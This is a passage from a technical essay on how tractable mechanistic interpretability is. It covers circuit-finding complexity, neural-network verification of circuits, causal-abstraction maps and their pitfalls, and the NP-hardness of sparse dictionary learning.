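The same method works for patching. If we patch no neurons, the network gives its usual output for the first input, and if we patch all of them, it gives the output for the second. Halving finds a set of neurons that is enough to switch the output when patched, and identifies one neuron in the set that the switch depends on. This might be useful for steering a network, since undoing the patch on that one neuron reverses the effect.

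However, the method gives us almost no control over the size of the circuit. Suppose that the behaviour depends on only ten particular neurons. The method returns every neuron up to the last of the ten. If we put the neurons in a random order, the last one comes at position 932 on average, so we discard less than a tenth of the network and learn the role of just one neuron. If the last of the ten is at the end of the order, the method returns the whole network.

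A better order helps a great deal. If we could rank the neurons by importance, with the ten at the front, the method would return exactly those ten. Researchers can estimate importance from the network's weights, or from how sensitive the output is to each neuron, but the quality of the circuit then depends on the quality of the estimate, which the theorem does not guarantee.

We could also go through the remaining neurons one at a time and delete each one that the circuit can do without. This takes about a thousand tests instead of ten, which is still little compute, and in this example it would find the ten neurons in any order. But it can miss the smallest circuit when neurons cancel each other out. Suppose three neurons add +1, −1 and +1 to an output that should be exactly 1. Deleting any one of them changes the output to 0 or 2, so all three seem necessary. Yet we can delete the second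 and third together, because their contributions add up to zero.

Leftover neurons also occur in practice. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained to have few nonzero weights, in the hope that their circuits would be small enough to understand.

The pruning method in this 2025 paper left a few components that had almost no effect on the task. The researchers removed these by hand while interpreting the circuits for three simple tasks, which took about a day per circuit.

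### Why circuits fail on new inputs

Circuits that reproduce a network's behaviour on the inputs used to find them often fail on others. Adolfi and colleagues argue that their results explain these "interpretability illusions". They say that automated methods solve a local problem and find something like a quasi-minimal circuit, while finding a circuit that works on every input is much harder.

This explanation seems to me only partly right.

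A circuit chosen because it works on one input is not guaranteed to work on any other, and this would be true even if every problem in the table were easy. In the friendship network, for example, the local test only requires a circuit to be right when the input is 1.

More data can fix much of this without any global search. Suppose we look for a circuit of at most 20 neurons in a network of 1,000, which gives about 10⁴² candidates. By a standard counting argument from learning theory, if a circuit matches the network on 10,000 random inputs, we can be 99 percent confident that it also matches on at least 99 percent of inputs from the same source. Finding a circuit that passes this test is still NP-hard in the worst case, but the problem stays in NP rather than moving up to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

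Experiments also suggest that the choice of data affects which circuit is found. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work in which the circuits found by one automated method changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined the behaviour. The method and its running time were the same for both sets of prompts, so the difference looks like the usual variation between estimates made from different samples.

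Quasi-minimality explains why a circuit can be larger and harder to read than necessary, but not why it can be unfaithful. Leftover neurons do not generally make a circuit less faithful, and restoring all the deleted neurons gives back the full network, which is faithful everywhere.

The complexity results matter most for inputs unlike any in the sample. No amount of data from one source can guarantee that a circuit will match the network on data from another. A circuit that provably matched the network on every input would give that guarantee, but finding the smallest such circuit is a problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The theorems therefore help to explain why researchers can't routinely replace local circuits with global ones, though they don't explain why the local ones fail.

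### Questions still open

Later papers tend to cite Adolfi and colleagues for the broad conclusion that circuit discovery is intractable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, describes it as intractable "in its naive form". This is a fair summary of what Adolfi and colleagues found about the smallest circuit, but their paper leaves some related questions unanswered.

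The most interesting question is whether we can quickly find a minimal circuit of any size. One always exists, because we can start from the full network and keep moving to a smaller working circuit inside it until there are none. The reduction from Clique doesn't show that finding one is hard, since it depends on a limit on size. But deleting neurons one at a time doesn't always find one, as the example of the three neurons that add +1, −1 and +1 shows.

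Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) show in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that if adding neurons to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, trying to delete each neuron once, in turn, always leaves a minimal circuit. For 1,024 neurons, this takes 1,024 tests. The three neurons don't meet the condition, because the first works alone but fails once we add the second. Hadad and colleagues guarantee the condition by requiring a stronger form of faithfulness, so each test takes far more computation. Their result doesn't settle the general question for circuits that only have to work when the other neurons are deleted.

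The gap in what is known about robustness is smaller. The problem is to find the largest number of neurons that a network can lose, whichever ones they are, without changing its output. The summary table in the paper by Adolfi and colleagues lists approximating this number as an open problem, although theorems in the appendix rule out getting within any fixed distance of it. The theorems don't settle whether we could get within a fixed percentage.

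## What does a circuit with a proof of correctness cost to compute?

Researchers usually test a circuit by running it on a list of inputs, which doesn't show how it behaves on slightly different ones. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a circuit closely matches the full network across a continuous region of images. Their search deletes a part of an image classifier only after a verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks, has shown that the remaining circuit still matches throughout that region.

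### Running the network and its circuit side by side

In the main experiment, each region consists of all the images close to any of three test images. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, "close" means no pixel differs by more than 0.01. The circuit passes if its score for the correct digit always stays within 2 points of the full network's score.

Verifiers normally take a single network and try to prove that its output stays within given limits. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. Both halves receive the same image, and the copy holds every neuron outside the circuit at zero. The verifier then bounds the gap between the two halves' scores.

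Sharing the input can make the bound much tighter. Suppose the input is a number x between 0 and 1, the full network computes 5x, and the circuit computes 4x. Bounding them separately gives ranges of 0 to 5 and 0 to 4, which allow a gap of up to 5. But for the same input, the difference is 5x − 4x = x, so the gap is at most 1.

Real networks are harder to bound because a neuron typically passes on its weighted sum only when the sum is positive. The verifier in these experiments, α,β-CROWN, encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines and carries the bounds through the layers. If the final bound is too loose, it picks a neuron and handles positive and negative sums separately, which allows tighter lines in each case. Splitting twenty neurons this way can produce a million cases, and exact verification is NP-hard. Hadad and colleagues capped the search at 45 seconds per test, so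 some tests end without an answer.

A second kind of proof addresses the objection that zero is an arbitrary value for a deleted neuron. The image stays fixed, and the deleted neurons can take any values they would have on some image in the region. We can also require both guarantees at once by joining three networks instead of two.

### Four degrees of minimality

Hadad and colleagues use a toy network to show that a circuit can be "minimal" in several senses. Its inputs are two bits, x₁ and x₂, and it has six parts:

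- part 1 outputs x₂
- parts 2 and 3 both output x₁
- parts 4 and 5 both output x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1
- part 6 always outputs 0.

The network XORs all six parts, so two equal values cancel. Parts 2 and 3 cancel, as do parts 4 and 5, and the output is x₂. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs x₂ on all four inputs.

| Kind of circuit | What it guarantees | Example | Tests for n parts | For n = 34 |
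|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is essential | All six parts | About log₂ n | 6 |
| Locally minimal | No single part can go | Parts 1, 2 and 3 | Up to n(n + 1)/2 | 595 |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it works | Parts 2 and 4 | n, under a condition explained below | 34 |
| Minimum | No smaller circuit works anywhere | Part 1 | 2ⁿ, by trying every set | 17 billion |

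The whole network is quasi-minimal because deleting part 1 breaks it, even though part 6 does nothing. (The paper's example of this weakest kind is parts 1 to 5, but deleting any one of those breaks the circuit, so it is locally minimal too.) Parts 1, 2 and 3 are locally minimal, but we can still delete 2 and 3 together. Parts 2 and 4 are subset-minimal because neither works alone. Subset-minimal is what "minimal" has meant so far.

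The binary search described earlier finds a quasi-minimal circuit. To find a locally minimal one, we go through the parts repeatedly, deleting any that are unnecessary, until a full pass deletes nothing. We may need more than one pass because deleting one part can make another unnecessary.

Neither method finds a small circuit in the toy network. Going through the parts one at a time, in any order, deletes only part 6, because removing any one of the other five upsets the cancellation.

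### When a single pass is enough

A single pass always ends in a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues call a faithfulness test with this property monotonic. The toy network's test is not monotonic, because part 1 passes alone but fails once we add part 2.

Monotonicity is enough to guarantee that the pass ends with a circuit C that has no smaller working circuit inside it. Suppose C did contain one, and let p be a part of C that the smaller circuit lacks. When the pass tried deleting p, everything in the smaller circuit was still there, so by monotonicity what remained would still have worked. The pass would therefore have deleted p, which contradicts p being in C.

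Hadad and colleagues prove that their test is monotonic under two conditions. First, the circuit must match the network on every image in a region, whatever values the deleted neurons take from images in a second region that contains the first. Second, if one image produces some values in one set of neurons and another image produces some values in a different set, a third image must produce both. Adding a neuron to the circuit then only replaces a range of values the test already allowed with one value from that range.

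A network with several layers can meet the mixing condition only if its later layers stay constant across the whole region. This is because each layer determines the next, so a first-layer state from one image can occur with a second-layer state from another only if both images lead to the same second-layer state. The proofs of faithfulness don't depend on this condition, but the guarantee that a single pass reaches a subset-minimal circuit does, so that guarantee is doubtful for realistic networks.

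### Finding the minimum from what breaks

Monotonicity also gives a way to find the minimum circuit. A blocking set is a group of parts that includes at least one part of every faithful circuit. If the test is monotonic, the blocking sets are exactly the groups whose deletion breaks the full network.

For example, suppose a network has parts A to E, and it breaks if we delete A, or B and C together, or C and D together. Every faithful circuit must then contain A, at least one of B and C, and at least one of C and D. The smallest set that meets all three conditions is A and C, so no faithful circuit has fewer than two parts. If the verifier certifies A and C, they form a minimum circuit. If it rejects them, then deleting B, D and E together breaks the network, so there is a blocking set we have not yet listed.

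Choosing the smallest set that overlaps every set on a list is the minimum hitting set problem. It is NP-complete, but the solver analyses only the list, not the network, and modern solvers often handle such lists quickly. Hadad and colleagues test deleting single parts first, then pairs, then triples. After each round, they run the solver on the blocking sets found so far and check its answer with the verifier. If the search continued to sets of every size, it would always reach the minimum.

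Building the list takes most of the work. A network with 34 neurons has 6,579 sets of one, two or three neurons, though the search can skip any that contain a known blocking set. Hadad and colleagues ran the tests on 14 parallel workers, with a limit of 30 seconds each, and used one image per circuit instead of three. Across 50 MNIST images, the solver's set was never larger than the circuit from a single pass, and in some runs the two were the same size. The verifier certified some of the solver's sets as faithful.

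Without monotonicity, the method can certify the wrong answer. In the six-part network, deleting any one of parts 1 to 5 breaks the full network, so the solver would have to include all five. Those five form a faithful circuit, so the method would give five as the minimum size, although part 1 alone is enough.

### What the proofs cost

The table compares two single-pass methods. One tests each deletion only on the three sample images, and the other requires a proof for each deletion. The parts are neurons for MNIST and filters for the others. A filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image. "Robust" is the share of sampled circuits that the verifier later confirmed across the whole region.

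| Images | Parts | Sampling: time | Sampling: size | Sampling: robust | Proof: time | Proof: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 34 | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 72 | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 |
| Runways | 8 | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 |

All the circuits in the last two columns are robust, because the method makes only deletions that pass verification. For MNIST, the guarantee adds about three neurons and makes the method take 2,000 times as long. For CIFAR-10, the method takes about 13,000 times as long.

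The low scores for sampling depend partly on the test. Hadad and colleagues also tried a looser test, which required only that the correct digit keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up. On MNIST, 73 percent of the sampled circuits passed it, with an average of 5.2 neurons, compared with 12.0 for the certified circuits. The size gap between certified and sampled circuits was therefore proportionally larger under the looser test.

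A wider region also makes the certified circuits larger. When each MNIST pixel could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, they kept 28.8 of the 34 neurons and took 1,700 seconds to find. None of the sampled circuits were robust across that region. A circuit certified for every possible image might have to keep almost all the neurons.

These networks are tiny. The MNIST network has 10,479 weights and biases, with layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons after the input. The runway network has so few filters that we could list all 256 possible circuits. Testing one deletion in the MNIST network takes about 18 seconds. At that speed, one pass through a million neurons would take seven months, and each test would also take longer in a larger network.

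Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN also won this year's contest between verifiers. The contest includes an image network with 138 million parameters, so size alone does not rule out verification. But the two networks in its vision transformer benchmark have at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. A two-person team took second place with a verifier they built in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool, so the tools may improve quickly. Ladner and Althoff (2026) note in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers do not currently scale to a full language model.

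Another option is to change the model until a proof becomes easy. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verified a circuit with three connections in a model the size of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The circuit chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark, and the full set of checks took 67 seconds. The checks cover only 1,280 fixed prompts. Fixing a prompt also fixes whether each neuron's sum is positive, so the verifier doesn't have to check the positive and negative cases separately. Somani also removed the model's normalisation layers, replaced some attention heads (the components that move information between words) with short programs, and retrained a few parameters. The checks came after these extensive changes, so they certify the modified model rather than the original. On a very similar task with brackets, the only exact circuit kept all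 144 attention heads.

### Shorter proofs from better understanding

Understanding a network can also reduce the computation needed to prove things about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They then proved lower bounds on each model's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

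| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Each model has a single attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it and copies the numbers it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues proved that if this kind of model is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the related inputs with four. This makes the second proof about four million times shorter than the first. The third proof is shorter still because it also uses the near-total dependence of attention on a number's size.

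The guaranteed accuracy falls because the explanation leaves out small effects, and a proof must assume that these combine in the worst possible way. If eₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, Kₗ is the most by which that layer can magnify a difference, and nₗ is the new error it adds, then

eₗ ≤ Kₗ eₗ₋₁ + nₗ.

If every layer can double a difference, ten layers can multiply an early error by 1,024. In practice, errors may mostly cancel, but a proof can't rely on this unless someone can show why they do. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to short proofs about larger models.

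The operation counts also leave out the work of understanding the models and designing the proofs, which people did by hand. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the approach to 100 networks that combine permutations of five objects. Proofs based on one explanation guaranteed nearly 100 percent accuracy for about half the networks and nothing for the rest, while proofs based on a rival explanation guaranteed nothing for any network. The length and strength of a proof can therefore be used to test how well an explanation fits.

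*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct such proofs automatically using a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activity of many layers with one shared list of features. This could remove the need to write a new proof for every model. The method gives useful bounds within individual multi-layer perceptron layers, but its errors are still too large to guarantee anything about a full model.

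### Fast circuits without a proof

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid both proofs and interventions. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the activity of a model's components on many inputs, then uses regression to predict each component from earlier ones. A penalty pushes most of the regression weights to zero, and the remaining connections form the circuit. The cost grows in proportion to

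M L(L − 1) d² / (2√ε),

where M is the number of inputs, L is the number of places in the model that we record, d is the number of components at each place, and ε is how far from the best fit we are willing to stop. There are L(L − 1)/2 pairs of places and d² possible connections between each pair, and the number of rounds of adjustment grows like 1/√ε.

This formula has no exponential term because the method never searches through sets of components. The method can still require a lot of computation when the components are learned features instead of neurons. If a model has 40 times as many features as neurons at each place, there are 1,600 times as many possible connections.

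Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 tasks with known circuits. It took an average of 16.3 seconds per task, compared with 49.1 for the strongest competing method, which needs extra forward and backward passes through the model for every input. Their accuracy was similar. CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 wrong or missing connections, and the competing method averaged 2.98. The competing method needs more computation as the text gets longer, while CircuitLasso's regression does not, so CircuitLasso is guaranteed to need less computation only when the texts are long enough.

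The time saving was larger on Gemma-2-9B, a language model with nine billion parameters. The task was to predict people's professions from their biographies after training on data in which profession and gender were linked. CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to select features for people to inspect, while an intervention-based method took 908. After the researchers removed the features related to gender, accuracy on balanced data was 81.5 percent with CircuitLasso and 77.1 percent with the other method. Retraining the final classifier raised the accuracies to 96.9 and 96.0 percent.

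Yin and colleagues acknowledge that CircuitLasso lacks the faithfulness guarantees of methods that optimise faithfulness directly. In GPT-2 small, it connected a feature for hunger and thirst to a later feature for words ending in "-self". They call this a spurious correlation, probably due to sentences in the data that contain both kinds of words. An intervention on the first feature could test whether it affects the second, but CircuitLasso uses only observations.

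*Certified Circuits* gives a guarantee that scales to GPT-2 small, though it concerns the data instead of the network. It runs any circuit-finding method on many random subsets of the examples and keeps the components that nearly all the runs select. If each run drops every example with probability 0.9, and we keep only components that more than 90 percent of runs select, then adding, removing or replacing up to four examples can't change those choices. This holds with high confidence instead of certainty, because the method estimates the percentages from a finite number of runs. A stable circuit can still be unfaithful, since every run may make the same mistake. For example, the link between hunger and "-self" could easily pass this test if the two kinds of words occur together throughout the data.

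## Does fitting the map by gradient descent find the abstraction the system uses?

Once we know which components of a network matter, we still need a map from their activations to the variables of an algorithm. Distributed alignment search fits this map by gradient descent. Researchers used it to find *left* and *right* in the trained equality network, and have since applied it to language models with billions of parameters. However, a map can pass the method's test without describing anything the network does.

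### Fitting a rotation

Geiger and colleagues introduce the method with a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and should output True only when both are 1. The proposed algorithm stores the inputs as p and q and then computes "p and q". The network has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it outputs True when h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8.

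Suppose we guess that h₁ stands for p. On the input (0, 1), both the algorithm and the network output False. If we replace p with its value on the input (1, 1), the algorithm's output changes to True. If we replace h₁ with its value on (1, 1), the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network's output stays False and the guess fails. Each neuron mixes x₁ and x₂, but rotating the axes by 20 degrees makes the first new coordinate x₁ and the second x₂. If we replace the first new coordinate with its value on (1, 1) and rotate back, the sum is 1.88 and the network's output changes to True, matching the algorithm's.

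In a larger network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so the method searches for it:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and a number of coordinates for each of the algorithm's variables.
2. Run the network on two inputs and rotate both sets of activations. Overwrite one variable's coordinates in the first set with those from the second, and rotate back.
3. Let the network finish its computation, and compare its output with the algorithm's output after the same swap.
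4. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the disagreement, and repeat with other pairs of inputs. The network's own weights never change.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the two outputs agree. The equality network's scores of 0.60 and 1.00 were interchange-intervention accuracies.

Gradient descent replaces the search through assignments of neurons to variables. For a layer of 768 neurons, the number of assignments has 367 digits, while a rotation has 294,528 angles, which gradient descent can adjust all at once. But gradient descent may not find the best rotation. Geiger and colleagues started from three random rotations and reported the best result. A low score can therefore mean that the network lacks the variable, that the search got stuck, or that the researchers chose the wrong layer or too few coordinates. In the first layer of the 16-neuron equality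 network, the score rose from 0.88 to 1.00 with more coordinates, but in the second layer it never exceeded 0.57.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number of coordinates together with the rotation, so the user no longer has to choose that number. The user still has to propose the algorithm, and Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to decide which algorithms to try.

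A map with a perfect score can still misidentify the variable. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, an early language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. For example, talking to someone in a taxi implies talking to someone in a car. They found 256 coordinates that behaved exactly like a variable for the relation between the two words. A second rotation split these coordinates into two parts, one for each word, with a score of 0.98. The coordinates held the identities of the two words, and later layers could work out the relation from them. The same check on the equality network scored 0.51, about chance level, so that network seems to store the relation itself.

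### A map that contains the algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction limits us to rotations. Sutter and colleagues considered every reversible map, and proved in 2025 that any algorithm for a task then fits any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can form a list, even an endless one, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
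- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with one neuron for each variable, in a suitable order, and at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail for language models with large vocabularies, though it seems to hold for most outputs in practice.

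The equality task, which has 81 inputs, illustrates the proof. No two inputs produce the same activations in a layer, so we can number the 81 activation patterns. We then choose new coordinates so that each one alone determines the pattern's number. The coordinate for *left* therefore determines whether a equals b, but only because it determines the whole input.

Suppose we borrow *left* from a second input and *right* from a third. The result combines three pattern numbers, and there are 81³ = 531,441 possible combinations. In 81 of them, all three numbers match, so the network produces those activations without a swap and already gives the right answer. The other 531,360 combinations never occur without a swap, so we can choose which activations represent them. For each one, we look up the algorithm's output and pick an unused setting of the activations that makes the network give that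 output. We won't run out of settings, because a small enough change to the activations doesn't alter a clear-cut output. The map is reversible because no two combinations share a setting, and it passes every test.

Sutter and colleagues repeat this construction layer by layer. It works even for an infinite list of inputs, because those inputs produce almost none of the possible activation values. The resulting map is a lookup table for the algorithm's answers. We could build another table for the procedure that stores only the identity of *a*.

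The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem decades ago. If any matching of states counts as implementation, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that many people expected causal requirements to block such arguments. The theorem shows that requiring the right behaviour under interventions is not enough to block them, at least when the interventions only borrow values from other inputs.

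### Untrained networks can pass

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent can find one. Sutter and colleagues tested this by replacing the rotation with a reversible neural network whose complexity they could vary. On the equality task, rotations did much worse in the last layer than in the first, as they had for Geiger and colleagues, while the more flexible maps scored close to 100 percent in every layer. The apparent location of the two equalities therefore depended on the kind of map. In untrained networks with random weights, the most complex maps scored over 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for chance.

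Another experiment used indirect object identification, in which a language model has to continue "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The models came from the Pythia family of language models and had between 31 and 410 million parameters. With a flexible map, the score was 100 percent for randomly initialised models of every size, though none of them could do the task. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task. A model that cannot do the task can still get a perfect score because the score counts only outputs after a swap, when the map itself can supply the answer.

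The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored nearly 100 percent before and after that point, but maps with one or two layers reached that score only later, and a rotation came close only at the end of training. As the network learned the task, the map had to supply less of the algorithm. This suggests that the simplest map that works is more informative than the score. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but could not justify it formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even they may supply part of the answer.

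Every kind of map failed on one algorithm, the one that stores the identity of a, scoring about 50 percent. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their maps, since further experiments suggested that the network does retain a's identity. So in practice the method can still reject an algorithm, but sometimes the cause is the limits of the fitted map rather than anything in the network.

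How hard it is to find an abstraction therefore depends on which maps we allow. If we allow all of them and the five assumptions hold, we don't need to search to decide whether a network implements an algorithm, because the answer is always yes. If each variable must have its own neurons, there may be exponentially many assignments to try. If we allow rotations, we get an optimisation problem that gradient descent often handles well, though without a guarantee. The question of whether a network implements an algorithm is well posed only once we limit the maps, but any limit is an assumption about how the network stores information. If we allow only linear maps, for example, we may miss variables that the network stores in some other way. Sutter and colleagues call this trade-off the non-linear representation dilemma.

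### Many explanations without flexible maps

Even a strict limit doesn't guarantee a single answer. Méloux and colleagues allowed no change of coordinates and found 159 perfect matches between their tiny network and two algorithms. They listed 56 formulas that compute the same function, so they probably missed many matches by testing only two. They found even more explanations when they started from circuits. The 85 working circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings of their neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 in total.

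Méloux and colleagues trained many networks, with two to five neurons in each hidden layer, and counted the explanations for each. The number of explanations rose quickly with the size of the network.

| | Median with two neurons per layer | Median with five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Matches found by starting from algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |
| Readings found by starting from circuits | 38 | 910,000 |

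The circuit counts are too low because the search skipped circuits that kept 70 percent or more of the network. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. The counts fell when one network had to compute several functions at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. But the problem doesn't seem limited to toy tasks, since the last few layers alone of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 working circuits.

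Even unlimited data would not settle which explanation is right. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) distinguishes this ambiguity from the instability of circuits estimated from small samples. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always help either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry of the model swaps two minimal explanations, so any preference that respects the symmetry ranks them equally. The same happens if a network contains two identical neurons and needs only one.

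Méloux and colleagues point out that we may not need a unique explanation if we only want to predict or control the network. That is reasonable if the competing explanations agree on the cases we care about, but they may not. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits produced by different defensible choices of method and found they were not functionally interchangeable.

### Are linear maps safe?

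The most common reply to the dilemma is to allow only linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations, and they find linear ones attractive because later parts of a network can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract. In 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. But smaller networks sometimes do. Some recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, learned to store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length.

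But linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers the absurd hypothesis that a language model chooses between "is" and "are" by the gender of the subject. In a simplified version of the example, let g be −1 in sentences about a man and +1 in sentences about a woman. Let n be the quantity that controls the verb, with "is" for negative values and "are" for positive ones. All the subjects are singular, so n is always −1, and the model doesn't use g to choose the verb.

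Suppose we change the coordinates to u = g and w = n − g. This linear map is reversible, since n = u + w. A sentence about a man has u = −1 and w = 0. If we replace its u with the u = 1 of a sentence about a woman and leave w alone, n becomes 1, and the model switches to "are". The verb changes because we chose to hold n − g fixed, which forces n to rise with g, though it looks as if gender controls the verb. A rotation can't stretch distances, and with these numbers it can raise n to at most 0, the boundary between the two verbs.

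Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction in the activations separates the inputs cleanly, another controls the output, and the gaps are large enough compared with the spread within each group. They prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

They also found such maps in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear change to just two coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, swapping gender strongly affected the verb. The more worrying case involved the plausible hypothesis that Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, adds two-digit numbers using a variable for whether to carry a one. If so, setting that variable to its "no carry" value from 18 + 11 while the model computes 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find this variable, but the slightly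 more flexible map found one that produced the predicted changes.

Further checks suggested that the model doesn't use it. Within the plane of the two coordinates, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer. For a variable the model does use (whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural), the two directions could line up. Deleting the whole plane lowered accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while deleting random planes left it at 99.1. This is strong evidence but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The same kind of map could also make the carry change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would do.

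### Other ways to rule out bad maps

Testing on new inputs can show that a map has memorised its training examples. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing in indirect object identification, the flexible map scored poorly on the new names. But the maps for gender and for the carry worked on sentences and sums outside the training data, so this test would not have detected a problem with them.

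A penalty for complexity has the same weakness. It would rule out a lookup table with half a million entries, but it would hardly affect a rotation with four extra numbers. Researchers would also have to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy is worth. They had already faced that question with probes, which are small models trained to predict a variable from a network's activations, and they never agreed on an answer.

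We could also check whether a swap produces activations that the network would never produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this problem. In the gender example, however, the swap can produce activations that look like those for an ordinary plural subject. Deleting the proposed variable, as in the addition experiment, tests more directly whether the network needs it.

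In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (March 2026), Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva test whether two networks work in the same way without specifying the algorithm either one uses. They make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether a network's activations are closer to those of one of its own variants or to those of the other network. If the variant and the other network are each closer about half the time, the comparison doesn't distinguish the two networks, so they probably share an interpretation. The score, called congruity, is then close to 1. It is 0 if each network is always closer to its own variants.

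They first tested the method on a task with known answers, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same solution. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

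Congruity on indirect object identification averaged 0.73 among Pythia models and 0.92 among GPT-2 models, but only 0.13 between the two families. This fits earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters also matched one with 2.8 billion, so researchers might be able to interpret the small one and apply the result to the large one.

That could save a lot of computation, but the earlier difficulties remain. To make variants of a pretrained model, researchers first need to know its circuit for the task. The comparison also counts activations as similar when a linear transformation turns one set into the other, so it too depends on an assumption about how networks store information.

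## Is it tractable to recover a network's features with sparse dictionaries?

Many researchers restrict themselves to linear maps because they suspect that networks store each concept, or feature, as its own direction in the space of activations. An activation would then be a sum of the directions of the features present in the input, each multiplied by the feature's strength. If they are right, we may not need to propose an algorithm before looking for its variables. We could collect many activations and work out which directions they are made of.

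### More features than neurons

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because networks have more features than neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, A, B and C, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The first neuron responds to all three features. If only A is present, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). We read each feature by measuring how far the activation extends along its direction, which gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. If we ignore the negative readings, we correctly find that only A is present, with strength 1.

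Researchers call this kind of storage superposition. It works best when few features are present at once, because every overlap between directions adds some error to the readings. Spaces with more dimensions have room for far more directions that barely overlap. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of stored features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even if we must be able to read each feature with a weighted sum.

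In dictionary learning, we try to recover the features by finding a list of directions, called a dictionary, such that each activation is a combination of only a few of them. We have to limit the size of the dictionary, because otherwise we could fit the data perfectly by giving every activation its own direction, which wouldn't explain anything. If we already know the dictionary and only want to find which features are present in a given activation, and how strongly, the problem is called sparse coding.

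### Hard in general, easier for random data

Both problems are NP-hard. *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (Tillmann, 2014) describes a reduction from covering problems to sparse coding. A covering problem can be pictured as a list of jobs and a list of people who can each do some of them. Each job becomes a coordinate, and each person becomes a direction with a 1 for every job they can do. The activation to explain has a 1 in every coordinate. If five people can together do every job, and no two of them can do the same job, their directions add up to this activation. Any combination that adds up to it must include someone for every job, so a fast method for finding the sparsest combination would also solve hard covering problems quickly.

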